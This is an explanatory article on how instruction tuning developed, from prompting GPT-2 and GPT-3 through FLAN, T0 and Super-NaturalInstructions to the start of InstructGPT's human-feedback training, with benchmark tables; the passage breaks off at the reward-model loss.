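# How instruction tuning made natural-language commands the main way to steer AI

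## How did people get a language model to do a task before they could simply tell it?

Instruction tuning is a stage of training that teaches a language model to carry out requests written in ordinary language. Researchers worked it out in 2021 and 2022, and it is the main reason anyone can now steer a chat assistant by typing what they want. Companies steer their products the same way, by writing down what the assistant should and must not do in a text that the software places before every conversation. Little of this would have worked in 2020. Language models could already translate, summarise and answer questions, but to get a translation, a person had to write a text that would plausibly continue with one.

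### A program that continues text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, a token averaged about 0.7 words (Brown, Mann and colleagues, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Always picking the most probable token is called greedy decoding, and picking at random according to the probabilities is called sampling.

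Training rests on the same prediction. At each position in a text the model assigns some probability to the token that really came next, and training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make that probability larger. For a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ, training minimises

−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

summed over all positions t. GPT-3 went through 300 billion tokens in this way, about 60% of them from a filtered crawl of the web and the rest from selected web pages, books and Wikipedia. The formula has no term for helpfulness, and it treats an order like any other sentence.

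A model with only this training is called a base model. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes such models as starting points, which developers adapt to respond directly to what users ask. The text that someone gives the model to continue is called the prompt. Before GPT-3, the standard way to make a base model do a particular task was fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of solved examples of that task. Fine-tuning worked well, but every new task needed a new dataset.

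### What a bare command produced

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, examined how GPT-3 responded to "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence. When it failed, it most often wrote another French sentence. At other times, with OpenAI's own translation prompt, it produced blanks or underscores, as on a worksheet not yet filled in.

Because a language model continues text, it could respond to a request to translate a French sentence with something other than the translation, such as more French. The request could come from a textbook, an exam or a story about a translator, and in many such documents the translation doesn't come next. Reynolds and McDonell explained that the model's probabilities cover the ways any person might have continued the text, rather than how one cooperative person would. Adding a new line after the French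 sentence, using the wording "Translate this French sentence to English", and adding quotation marks each made a translation more likely. The model could still produce more French, since a passage to be translated can run over several lines and contain its own quotations.

When Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the first sentence of a news article to continue, it often wrote replies and follow-up posts, as if the sentence were a tweet. To get articles instead, they put three earlier news articles before the sentence in the prompt.

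The table below puts one request in three forms. The sentences are made up for illustration, and a slash stands for a line break.

| Form of the request | Prompt | What can plausibly follow |
|---|---|---|
| Bare command | Translate French to English: Le musée ferme à six heures. | A translation, but also more French about the museum, or the next exercise |
| Document to complete | French: Le musée ferme à six heures. / English: | Hardly anything except an English version of the sentence |
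| Three worked examples | French: Il pleut. / English: It is raining. / French: J'ai faim. / English: I am hungry. / French: La porte est ouverte. / English: The door is open. / French: Le musée ferme à six heures. / English: | An English version, of one sentence, in the same plain style |

Only the first of these reads as an instruction. The other two get the translation by making everything else improbable.

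### Putting the task into words

Researchers were trying to state tasks in language some time before GPT-3. In the 2010s, models were usually built for one task, so a translation system had no input telling it to translate. In *The Natural Language Decathlon*, McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018) made the task part of the input. They used ten existing datasets, covering tasks such as translation, summarisation, sentiment analysis and converting questions into database queries, and rewrote every example as a question, a context and an answer. For translation, the question could be "What is the translation from English to German?" and the context the English text. They then trained one network on all ten datasets.

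Researchers hoped a model that had learned many tasks from descriptions could do a new task from a related description. McCann and colleagues reported some zero-shot ability in text classification, meaning that their model could do some tasks without having trained on examples of them. Training one model on all ten tasks together had mixed effects. Their best joint model scored 13.7 on translation, while the same network trained only on translation scored 25.5 (in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100). On extracting relations from text, joint training raised the score from 15.6 to 34.7. All ten tasks still came with labelled data, including 392,702 training examples for one of them. When a fixed question is repeated that often, it may work as little more than a label for the dataset.

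GPT-2 could attempt tasks without training on labelled data. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company had trained it only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and that it had still developed rudimentary reading comprehension, translation and summarisation. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reported that, when given a document followed by questions, GPT-2 scored 55 F1 (a measure of word overlap with the right answer) on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. It matched or beat three of four baseline systems without using any of the 127,000 or more training examples.

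To get a summary, people gave the model an article with "TL;DR:" at the end. This stands for "too long; didn't read", and people on internet forums put it before a short version of a long post, so it gave a model trained on web pages good evidence that a summary came next. This prompt is perhaps the clearest example of the method, because it contains no request.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion, and Brown and colleagues tested it in three settings. In the few-shot setting, the prompt included as many solved examples as would fit, usually 10 to 100. The one-shot prompt included a single example, and the zero-shot prompt included only a description of the task in words. The parameters stayed fixed in all three settings, so the examples could affect the model's output only as text in the prompt.

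| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English (BLEU) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| English to French (BLEU) | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 |
| WebQuestions, factual questions (%) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| TriviaQA, quiz questions (%) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| CoQA, conversational questions (F1) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage (%) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| Removing stray symbols from a word (%) | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |

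GPT-3 became famous for its few-shot results, where the prompt included examples of the task. It beat systems fine-tuned for TriviaQA and came close to those fine-tuned for WebQuestions. The zero-shot results, where the prompt only described the task in words, are the ones that matter for instructions, and they were much more uneven. On WebQuestions, GPT-3 scored a third as high with only a description as it did with examples.

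Some of that gap had little to do with ability. In LAMBADA, the answer is always the last word of a passage. Brown and colleagues pointed out that a language model isn't given this rule, so it also assigns probability to continuations longer than one word. A set of fill-in-the-blank examples conveys the rule, but a single example was not enough and lowered the score. They also conceded that zero-shot tasks can be unfair to people. For example, someone asked for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash would not know which columns to include.

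### Teaching the task, or pointing to it?

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 was learning from the examples in the prompt or whether the examples only indicated which of its existing abilities to use. Their paper's title suggests learning, and the last row of the table gives some evidence for it. Text like "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" is unlikely to occur in training data together with its solution. The model could barely handle such text from a description, but with examples it got two thirds right.

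Reynolds and McDonell argued for the other reading, at least for tasks such as translation. Ten sentence pairs are too few to teach anyone French. If the model already has the vocabulary and grammar, the examples can only help it identify the task, and a better-worded prompt without examples should work as well. They tested this on French-to-English translation with Babbage and Curie, two models in OpenAI's commercial service whose sizes they had to infer. OpenAI's zero-shot prompt scored 18.7 BLEU on Curie when they reproduced it. A prompt made of the two language names and colons, like the second row of the first table, scored 33.3. A prompt describing how a "masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase" scored 32.9, and OpenAI's format with ten examples scored 27.9.

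So on Curie, changing the wording helped more than adding ten examples. On the smaller Babbage, the ten examples scored higher than the colon prompt, 25.1 to 23.5, though the translator scene beat both with 26.5. None of these prompts reached the 38.3 that OpenAI had reported for 64 examples on a model of about Curie's size, and the two researchers could not rerun that test because of limits on the service. They acknowledge that this is only one task. They suspected that in many zero-shot failures the model never attempted a translation, and that with these removed the zero-shot and 64-shot scores would be nearly level, but they did not run that comparison.

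Both readings are probably right for different tasks. Models had already learned to translate during training, but they seem much more likely to have learned the symbol puzzles from the prompt itself. The view that prompts locate existing abilities was more practical for people who wanted to use the models, since it gave them a reason to work on their wording.

### Prompt craft

People were already working out how to write prompts, mostly outside academic journals. Reynolds and McDonell credit bloggers such as Gwern Branwen, users of OpenAI's service and players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure that ran on GPT-3. Reynolds and McDonell organized the tricks and proposed a reason why they worked. They argue that a prompt should fit the wanted continuation and no other.

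Besides naming the task directly or giving examples, users could set up a familiar situation that implied the task. Suppose someone wanted GPT-3 to explain things simply and thoroughly and to point out mistakes. "Prompt Programming for Large Language Models: Beyond the Few-Shot Paradigm" warned that writing exactly that in the prompt might well produce a comic dialogue in which one speaker keeps telling the other that he is wrong and gets more and more exasperated. A conversation between a teacher and a student was more reliable, because readers expect a teacher to explain things and correct mistakes. In early 2021, plainly stating what you wanted was a weak way to get it, so skilled users wrote fictional scenes instead.

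Examples could also mislead the model. Adding one solved example to the colon prompt lowered Curie's score from 33.3 to 27.6. Reynolds and McDonell examined the outputs and found that the model was treating the example as part of a continuing story, so content from the example appeared in the next translation.

For questions that need reasoning, they recommended prompts that delay the answer, such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." If the answer has to be the first token, the model has only one pass of computation to find it. If the model writes intermediate steps first, it can use them as context when it predicts the answer.

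*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) showed in the same month how fragile all this was. The researchers gave a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters four film reviews labelled Positive or Negative and asked for the label of a fifth. Changing only the order of the four reviews could raise accuracy from 54.3%, about chance, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time. The order gives no information about the task, so it would not have mattered to a person who had understood the task from the examples.

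More examples did not reliably help. The spread stayed wide with 16 of them, and in some cases with larger models too. On DBPedia, where the task is to sort texts into 14 topics, the first example lowered mean accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%. Zhao and colleagues traced the trouble to three leanings in the model's output:

- It favours labels that occur often in the prompt. In a test of factual recall with four examples, half of the outputs (50.2%) repeated one of the four example answers, when only 24.7% should have.
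- It favours labels near the end of the prompt. With three positive reviews followed by a negative one, nearly 90% of the predictions were Negative.
- It favours words that are common in its training text. On DBPedia it predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist", though the dataset has equal numbers of both.

Their remedy measures the model's bias toward each label and corrects for it. It first replaces the fifth review with one that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give Positive and Negative 50% each, but with one two-example prompt GPT-3 gave Positive 61.8%. The method then divides each label's probability for a real review by its probability for the empty one, and chooses the label with the larger result. A review that gets 60% Positive scores 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for Positive and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for Negative, so the prediction changes to Negative. With two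 labels, this is the same as raising the threshold for Positive from 50% to 61.8%.

The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points and reduced the variation in accuracy between prompts. Such a large gain from a simple shift suggests that the model often had the information to tell the reviews apart, but the prompt had biased its answers. The correction requires access to the model's probabilities, and it works only on short answers with known alternatives, so it can't help with open-ended tasks such as writing a letter.

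### The Turking Test

Unlike these experiments, *The Turking Test* (Efrat and Levy, 2020) tested instructions as people give them to one another, with several requirements and a few prohibitions. It gave GPT-2 guidelines like those written for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the marketplace for small paid tasks that the paper is named after. Much of the data in language research comes from such workers, so the guidelines already exist, and ordinary adults have shown that they can follow them.

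The model had three annotation tasks. For SNLI, a dataset about logical relations between sentences, the model received a photo caption and had to write one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For SQuAD, it had to write questions that a given Wikipedia paragraph answers, and for NewsQA, questions about the highlights of a news story.

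Efrat and Levy graded generously. If an output began with a valid answer, they ignored whatever came after it, because GPT-2 rarely stopped on its own. They allowed introductory phrases such as "Here are the nouns of the sentence:". They tried both greedy decoding and sampling and reported the better result for each task. Before that, they had repeatedly rewritten the instructions and kept the versions that worked best with the model. They also lowered the requirements. The three SNLI sentences could come in any order and without labels, and SQuAD required only three questions and no answers, while the original guidelines asked for five questions with answers. Ten college graduates judged 500 outputs per task.

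GPT-2 followed the instructions in only two of its outputs for SNLI (0.4%), one for SQuAD (0.2%) and 21 for NewsQA (4.2%). Efrat and Levy then applied an even easier criterion: whether an output would have been right for some other caption, paragraph or story. Only 12% of outputs passed for SNLI, 6% for SQuAD and 22% for NewsQA.

The errors are more instructive than the scores. In 24% of the NewsQA outputs GPT-2 added to the highlights, and in 19% of the SNLI outputs it went on writing instructions. In both cases it continued the text it was given, as with the second French sentence, but at greater length. The NewsQA guidelines also explicitly ruled out "why" and "how" questions, apart from kinds with short answers such as "how many", but 49% of the outputs that Efrat and Levy examined broke this rule.

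They then tried simpler tasks, in case the guidelines had been too difficult. Asked to list all the nouns in a sentence, GPT-2 succeeded 9% of the time. When the request included a two-part condition, such as listing only plural nouns that start with a vowel, it succeeded 3.5% of the time. Asked to write the nth word of a sentence, it was right in 2.0% of cases, while a program that always answered "the" would have scored 6.4%. Nearly half of its outputs on this task just repeated the sentence or the request. It gave the correct nth letter 1.3% of the time, partly because the model receives tokens rather than letters.

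Efrat and Levy still thought instructions were better in principle than few-shot prompts. Instructions can contain examples, so they can do everything a few-shot prompt does, and they can also state what not to do. From a dozen NewsQA questions that don't use "why", a model could only guess that "why" is forbidden, but an instruction can state the rule in one sentence. However, GPT-2 handled prohibitions and added conditions badly.

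Efrat and Levy's results are weak evidence about GPT-3, the best model of the day, because they couldn't test it. It had already been published, with more than a hundred times as many parameters as the model they used, but they had applied to OpenAI for access in June 2020 and were still waiting. They thought that a larger model might pass, or one trained on instructional text. They also left open the possibility that language models would need some connection to the world beyond text before they could follow instructions at all. Google's researchers took up training on instructions in 2021 with FLAN, and compared its performance with GPT-3's zero-shot scores.

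## How did FLAN and T0 teach models to carry out instructions they had never seen?

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues started with a Google base model that responded to commands much as GPT-3 did. Asked to translate "The dog runs." into French, it wrote "The dog runs after the cat". With plain instructions, it scored close to zero on most tasks that call for written output. The researchers then fine-tuned it on dozens of tasks phrased as instructions, and it began to carry out instructions for kinds of task that the fine-tuning had left out. They called the method instruction tuning and the resulting model FLAN, for Finetuned Language Net.

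### Turning datasets into instructions

The method needs very little new data. Researchers had already labelled many datasets for single tasks, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, but these did not include instructions. Wei and colleagues took 62 of them and wrote ten templates for each. A template is a request in ordinary words with gaps. A program fills the gaps from one example in the dataset, which gives a prompt and the answer the model should produce.

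Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). A dataset item might contain the premise "Every shop on the island closes on Sundays", the hypothesis "The island's bookshop closes on Sundays" and a label meaning that the hypothesis follows. The table below shows this item in three templates, with slashes marking line breaks. FLAN's training data used the wording in the top row. The wording in the middle row, with quotation marks added, comes from T0, a similar model that Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) presented soon afterwards in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. The item and the wording in the bottom row are made up for illustration.

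| Template | Prompt | Answer to learn |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN | Every shop on the island closes on Sundays. / Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that "The island's bookshop closes on Sundays."? / OPTIONS: / - Yes / - It's impossible to say / - No | Yes |
| T0 | If "Every shop on the island closes on Sundays" is true, is it also true that "The island's bookshop closes on Sundays"? | Yes |
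| Turned around | Every shop on the island closes on Sundays. / Write a sentence that must be true if the sentence above is true. | The island's bookshop closes on Sundays. |

In the turned-around version, the model has to write the hypothesis instead of judging it. This is close to the SNLI task that GPT-2 almost always failed in the Turking Test. Wei and colleagues wrote up to three such templates per dataset to add variety. With film reviews, for instance, the model has to write a review.

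Researchers had often scored a model by checking whether "yes" or "no" got the higher probability, but a model may spread its probability for yes over many other phrases that mean the same thing. FLAN solves this problem by listing the answer options in the prompt, which gives the model the exact wording to choose from.

The examples from all the datasets then go into one mixture, each in a randomly chosen template. Wei and colleagues used at most 30,000 examples from any dataset, so that the biggest ones did not dominate. The training objective is still next-token prediction, but it now covers only the answer. For an instruction I, an input x and an answer of tokens y₁ to yₙ, training minimises

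−Σ log p(yₜ | I, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

summed over the positions t in the answer. Compared with the formula for base models, the text to predict is now always a response to a request. The tuning took about 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips and added less than 2% to the number of training steps.

### Leaving out whole kinds of task

A model that trains on film reviews and then classifies new ones may have learned only that task. Some earlier work set a harder test by leaving a dataset out of training, but other datasets for the same task could stay in the training mixture. Wei and colleagues grouped their datasets into 12 clusters by type of task and left out an entire cluster at a time. To test natural language inference, they trained a model on no inference data. They also removed the paraphrase datasets, because deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing is similar to inference.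 They repeated the training for each cluster they tested, so FLAN's published scores come from several models, each trained with different clusters left out.

Sanh and colleagues trained one main model and left four types of task out of its training: inference, sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to (coreference), and deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses. They left out inference partly because most people can do it without being taught.

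Both teams admit that the borders between types of task are partly a matter of judgement. Held-out tasks were left out of instruction tuning, but the base model may have already met something similar on the web. Sanh and colleagues point out that some websites consist of trivia questions with their answers, which in effect are training data for that task. Wei and colleagues searched the base model's training text for their test examples and found a good deal of overlap, mostly in background passages, but no sign that it had substantially raised the scores.

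### How well FLAN did

FLAN had 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. The table compares FLAN with its base model, LaMDA-PT, and with GPT-3 on six of the datasets. FLAN's figures are averages over its templates.

| Task | LaMDA-PT, zero-shot | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English (BLEU) | 7.2 | 21.2 | 39.2 | 35.5 |
| English to French (BLEU) | 11.2 | 25.2 | 32.6 | 32.9 |
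| ANLI R3, inference (%) | 39.3 | 34.5 | 40.2 | 47.0 |
| CB, inference (%) | 42.9 | 46.4 | 82.1 | 64.1 |
| StoryCloze, choosing a story's ending (%) | 79.5 | 83.2 | 87.7 | 92.2 |
| Winogrande, coreference (%) | 68.3 | 70.2 | 77.7 | 67.3 |

The best-known result is that FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. In reaching that count, Wei and colleagues tried each template on spare labelled examples, where a dataset had them, and used the test score of the one that did best rather than the average across templates. On CB, an inference dataset, the best template scored 83.9% and the average one 64.1%, although CB has only 56 test examples. Sanh and colleagues refused to choose templates this way, because a model that needs labelled examples to find a good prompt isn't really working zero-shot. But GPT-3's scores in the comparison probably had the same advantage. When Sanh and colleagues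 gave GPT-3 ten differently worded prompts for RTE, another inference dataset, the wording that OpenAI had published scored 58.8%, and the median of the other nine was 53%, barely better than guessing.

Comparing FLAN with LaMDA-PT, its untuned base model, measures the effect of tuning better than comparing it with GPT-3, a different model trained on different data. On RTE, for example, LaMDA-PT scored 73.3% before any tuning, while GPT-3 scored 63.5%, so part of FLAN's lead over GPT-3 on that task came from its base model.

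The base model, LaMDA-PT, scored 7.2 on French-to-English translation with no examples and 34.7 with five. FLAN scored 35.5 with no examples, after tuning that included no translation. It seems that the base model could already translate, and that tuning on other tasks was enough to make it do so from a written request. Reynolds and McDonell had suspected that GPT-3 could already translate too, but they had to search for a prompt that worked.

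FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven commonsense and coreference tasks. Many of these tasks ask for the most likely end of an unfinished sentence or story, which is what a base model already predicts, and Wei and colleagues concluded that instructions there are largely redundant. Instructions could also lower T0's scores. On HellaSwag, which asks how a short description continues, its median score was 33.65% with instructions and 57.93% without them. On Winogrande, leaving them out made little difference.

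FLAN also failed at some very simple requests. It answered incorrectly when asked for the second word of a sentence, as GPT-2 usually had in the Turking Test. When told to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish.

### What the gains depended on

To find what caused the improvement, Wei and colleagues changed one part of the training setup at a time. They varied the number of task clusters from one to seven and tested each model on inference, commonsense reasoning and answering questions without a source text. The average score rose with every added cluster except sentiment analysis, and it was still rising at seven. Using up to four datasets per cluster instead of one added almost 10% on average. Using ten templates per dataset instead of one made almost no difference, which surprised the researchers, who had written ten to keep the model from overfitting to one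 wording.

Tuning substantially raised scores on held-out tasks for models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but, unexpectedly, lowered them for models with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that learning the roughly 40 training tasks may have used up a small model's whole capacity, while a large model had room left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

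They also tested whether the instructions mattered, since training on many tasks at once might have been enough to improve performance on unseen ones. One version of the model was trained on inputs and answers without instructions, such as "The dog runs." paired with its French translation. Another had only a label in front of each input, such as "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]". The table gives average scores on held-out tasks.

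| Training prompts | Test prompts | Inference | Reading comprehension | Questions without a source text | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (FLAN) | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Input only | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Label | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Label | Label | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |

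The model trained on bare inputs was likely to do badly because it first saw instructions in the test. A fairer comparison is with the model that was given dataset names in both training and testing. It averaged 47.0 and FLAN averaged 55.2, so written instructions raised the score by about eight points over dataset names. Dataset names did better on inference, which Wei and colleagues attribute largely to a high score on CB, a very small dataset. These results are reasonable evidence that instructions helped the model generalise, but much weaker evidence that it understood their meaning. A sentence shares more words with other sentences than a dataset's name does, and that alone could make it more useful on a new task.

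Instruction tuning also worked with few-shot prompting. Adding up to 16 solved examples to the prompt for a held-out task improved FLAN's scores on every task cluster and made them vary less between templates.

### T0 and the public pool of prompts

FLAN left open whether smaller models could benefit from instruction tuning and whether varying the wording of instructions was worth the effort. T0, an 11-billion-parameter model from the open research collaboration BigScience, had more encouraging results on both points. It was built on T5, which has one part that reads the prompt and another that writes the answer. T5 was first trained to restore words removed from a text, then given some training in predicting how a text continues, before instruction tuning began.

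BigScience asked the research community to write the templates. Thirty-six people from 24 institutions in eight countries contributed, and the public pool grew to 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. A prompt had to be grammatical and clear to a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task, but the organisers otherwise encouraged variety. In one prompt for detecting paraphrases, the writer poses as an administrator of the website Quora and asks whether two questions are duplicates that can be merged.

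T0 matched or beat every size of GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, though it had about a sixteenth as many parameters as the largest GPT-3. The exceptions were HellaSwag and Winogrande. Sanh and colleagues based the count of 9 on T0's median score across all their prompts, so it is more cautious than FLAN's 20 of 25. They also tested T0, along with two versions trained on more datasets, on 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of unusual and difficult problems such as logic puzzles. At least one of the three models beat all the ordinary language models available for comparison on 13 of the tasks.

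Sanh and colleagues tested whether varied prompts made T0 less sensitive to wording by measuring the spread of its scores across prompts, using the interquartile range (the range covered by the middle half of the scores). Training with even one prompt per dataset clearly raised scores on held-out tasks, but it did not consistently narrow the spread. Going from one prompt to an average of 5.7 raised the median on 8 of the 11 datasets and narrowed the spread on 7. Adding turned-around prompts, for an average of about 8, raised the median on 9 and narrowed the spread on 8. Adding training datasets did less to narrow the spread. Going from 39 to 49 raised the median on all five test datasets in that experiment but narrowed the spread on only one.

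Extra prompts helped T0 but hardly helped FLAN, and tuning improved T0's 3-billion-parameter version although it had harmed Google's 8-billion-parameter model. Sanh and colleagues suggest that T5's different original training may explain the smaller models' success. They also point to their contributors' prompts, which they describe as more varied in length and style than Google's. Neither team ran an experiment to decide between these explanations, so FLAN's apparent size threshold looks specific to its training recipe rather than general.

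Sanh and colleagues wrote that they "remain agnostic" about why prompts help. The leading hypothesis was that models learn to understand prompts as instructions, but other work had already found that irrelevant prompts could help a model learn a task about as well as sensible ones. Sanh's team claimed only that prompts are a natural format for training on many tasks, and that such training carries over to new ones.

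### Instructions with things to avoid

FLAN's instructions averaged about 8 words. Months before FLAN appeared, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) had tried the same idea with much longer instructions in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*. Like Efrat and Levy, they used guidelines that researchers had written for paid annotators. They split the guidelines of nine datasets into 61 small tasks and sorted each task's text into fixed fields, including a definition, things to avoid, points of emphasis, and good and bad examples with reasons. They called the collection Natural Instructions. People working from these instructions answered more than 96% of a sample correctly.

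Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned BART, a model with only 140 million parameters, on 49 of the tasks and tested it on the other 12. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, a 0-to-100 measure of how much of a reference answer's wording an output reproduces in the same order. BART scored 13 without instructions and 32 with them. GPT-3, given the same instructions without further training, scored 24. Separate models trained on each test task averaged 66, so instructions closed about a third of the gap between BART's score without them and that average. Training on more tasks helped only when the model had the instructions.

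Because the text was in separate fields, the researchers could also check which kind of instruction helped. With a one-sentence command, BART scored 20. Adding the definition raised this to 30, and adding the things to avoid instead raised it to 25. Most of the gain from listing things to avoid came from tasks that ask for a minimal change to a text, where the score rose from 34 to 58. On classification, it fell from 7 to 4. Bad examples lowered scores overall. Removing them from the full instructions raised BART's score from 32 to 35 and GPT-3's from 24 to 44.

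These are among the earliest results on training a model with explicit prohibitions, but they give little information about whether it obeyed them. ROUGE-L compares wording, so an answer that breaks a rule can still score well if the rest resembles the reference. In tasks that call for a minimal change, a model can score well by copying most of its input. Someone who writes a rule usually needs to know how often the model will break it. Efrat and Levy had counted how often GPT-2 asked a forbidden "why" or "how" question, but the main scores for FLAN, T0 and Natural Instructions measure only average answer quality.

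### From 61 tasks to 1,616

More tasks had helped in all three projects, so the next step was to collect many more. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) assembled 1,616 tasks in 55 languages with the help of 88 contributors. Each task has a definition, averaging 57 words, and most have good and bad examples. Wang and colleagues trained Tk-Instruct, an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, on 757 of the tasks and tested it on 119 English tasks of other types. The prompts included the definition and two solved examples, so this was a few-shot test.

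| Model | ROUGE-L on unseen English tasks |
|---|---|
| T5, without instruction tuning | 30.2 |
| T0 | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 62.0 |
| T5, trained on the test tasks themselves | 74.3 |

InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3 using human ratings, had 16 times as many parameters as Tk-Instruct. The comparison favours Tk-Instruct, which was trained on prompts in exactly this format. T0's result is more surprising. T0 was the same size as Tk-Instruct, used the same kind of base model, and had followed new instructions well in its own tests, yet here it barely beat T5 without any instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues suspect that their instructions were too different in style from the ones T0 had learned from. If so, T0 had learned to handle new tasks phrased in a familiar style, which is narrower than following instructions in general.

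Another experiment supports this reading. Wang and colleagues trained smaller models (3 billion parameters) on different parts of the instructions, then tested them on the same parts or on others.

| Training prompts | Tested with the definition only | Tested with two examples only |
|---|---|---|
| Definition only | 45.0 | 36.4 |
| Two examples only | 22.4 | 49.3 |
| Both | 42.1 | 49.0 |

A model trained on examples was poor at using a definition, and one trained on definitions made less use of examples. Training on both largely solved the problem. This suggests that training a model on more kinds of instruction helps it follow more kinds, but that developers cannot count on good results with kinds they left out.

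The number of tasks mattered much more than the amount of data for each. Each doubling of the number of tasks brought roughly the same gain, up to the full 757, while using more than 64 examples per task brought no further improvement. Training on more tasks could also make up for having a smaller model. A smaller T5 trained on 757 tasks scored 48.0, about the same as the 3-billion-parameter model trained on 128 tasks (48.4).

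Google scaled up its recipe in the same year with Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of its larger PaLM model. *The Flan Collection* (2023) describes how the 2022 version of Google's training data merged the most popular public collections and added new templates and a mixture of prompt formats. Training on the merged data gave better results than training on the original FLAN data, Super-NaturalInstructions, or an extended version of T0's pool, both on tasks included in the training and on two held-out benchmarks, MMLU (exam questions) and BBH (hard BIG-bench tasks).

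By then there was good evidence that instruction tuning carried over to new academic tasks. The number of tasks had grown more than their form had changed. A prompt usually contained one request, and the expected answer was usually short, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge of their own collection. FLAN's training examples had at most 1,024 tokens of input, too few for most summarisation datasets, and 256 tokens of output. None of these tests gave a model contradictory instructions from different people, or a job of many steps in which it had to follow a rule throughout. Researchers had also found these tasks useful to study, but they were not necessarily the ones that people bring to an assistant. OpenAI built InstructGPT largely around requests from its own customers, and on such requests OpenAI's raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of models tuned on the FLAN and T0 data.

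## What did InstructGPT add, and what did "following instructions" mean in it?

FLAN and T0 learned from datasets in which every question came with an answer. OpenAI's customers mostly wanted things that have no single right answer, such as adverts, stories and lists of ideas. To train GPT-3 on requests like these, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, as they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). These labellers wrote good answers to some requests and ranked the model's answers to others. The researchers called the resulting models InstructGPT, and OpenAI later trained ChatGPT in much the same way.

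### Collecting the requests

OpenAI needed instructions to train on, but people seldom sent any to GPT-3, presumably because it handled them badly. The labellers therefore wrote the first ones themselves. They made up tasks, wrote instructions with several solved examples, and based other instructions on uses that people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's service. OpenAI trained an early model on this material and released it for testing in early 2021. Customers could try it on a web page called the Playground, where OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they typed.

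Most of the later prompts came from that page. Ouyang and colleagues give invented but realistic examples of what customers wrote for each model. To get a simple summary from GPT-3, a customer might write that a second grader had asked what a passage meant, paste in the passage, and end with "I rephrased it for him in plain terms that a second grader could understand:". With the early InstructGPT, the customer could write "Summarize this for a second-grade student:" and paste in the text.

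### Three steps of training

| Step | Training prompts | From labellers | From customers | What the labellers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | Wrote a good answer to each prompt |
| Comparisons | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | Ranked four to nine answers to each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The demonstration step resembles FLAN's tuning, except that people wrote the answers, which in FLAN came from dataset labels. The model went through the demonstrations 16 times. After the first pass, it got worse at predicting the wording of demonstrations it had not trained on, which is normally a sign to stop training. But people preferred answers from models trained for longer. When requests are open-ended, a model can write better answers while getting worse at predicting what one labeller wrote.

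Comparisons measure quality more directly, and people can compare things that they could not produce themselves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. People watched pairs of one-to-two-second clips and chose the better one in each pair. About an hour of this was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would be hard to score with a formula. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) then applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. InstructGPT extended it to whatever customers asked for.

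The rankings train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. OpenAI's had 6 billion parameters. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y₁ and a less preferred answer y₂, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

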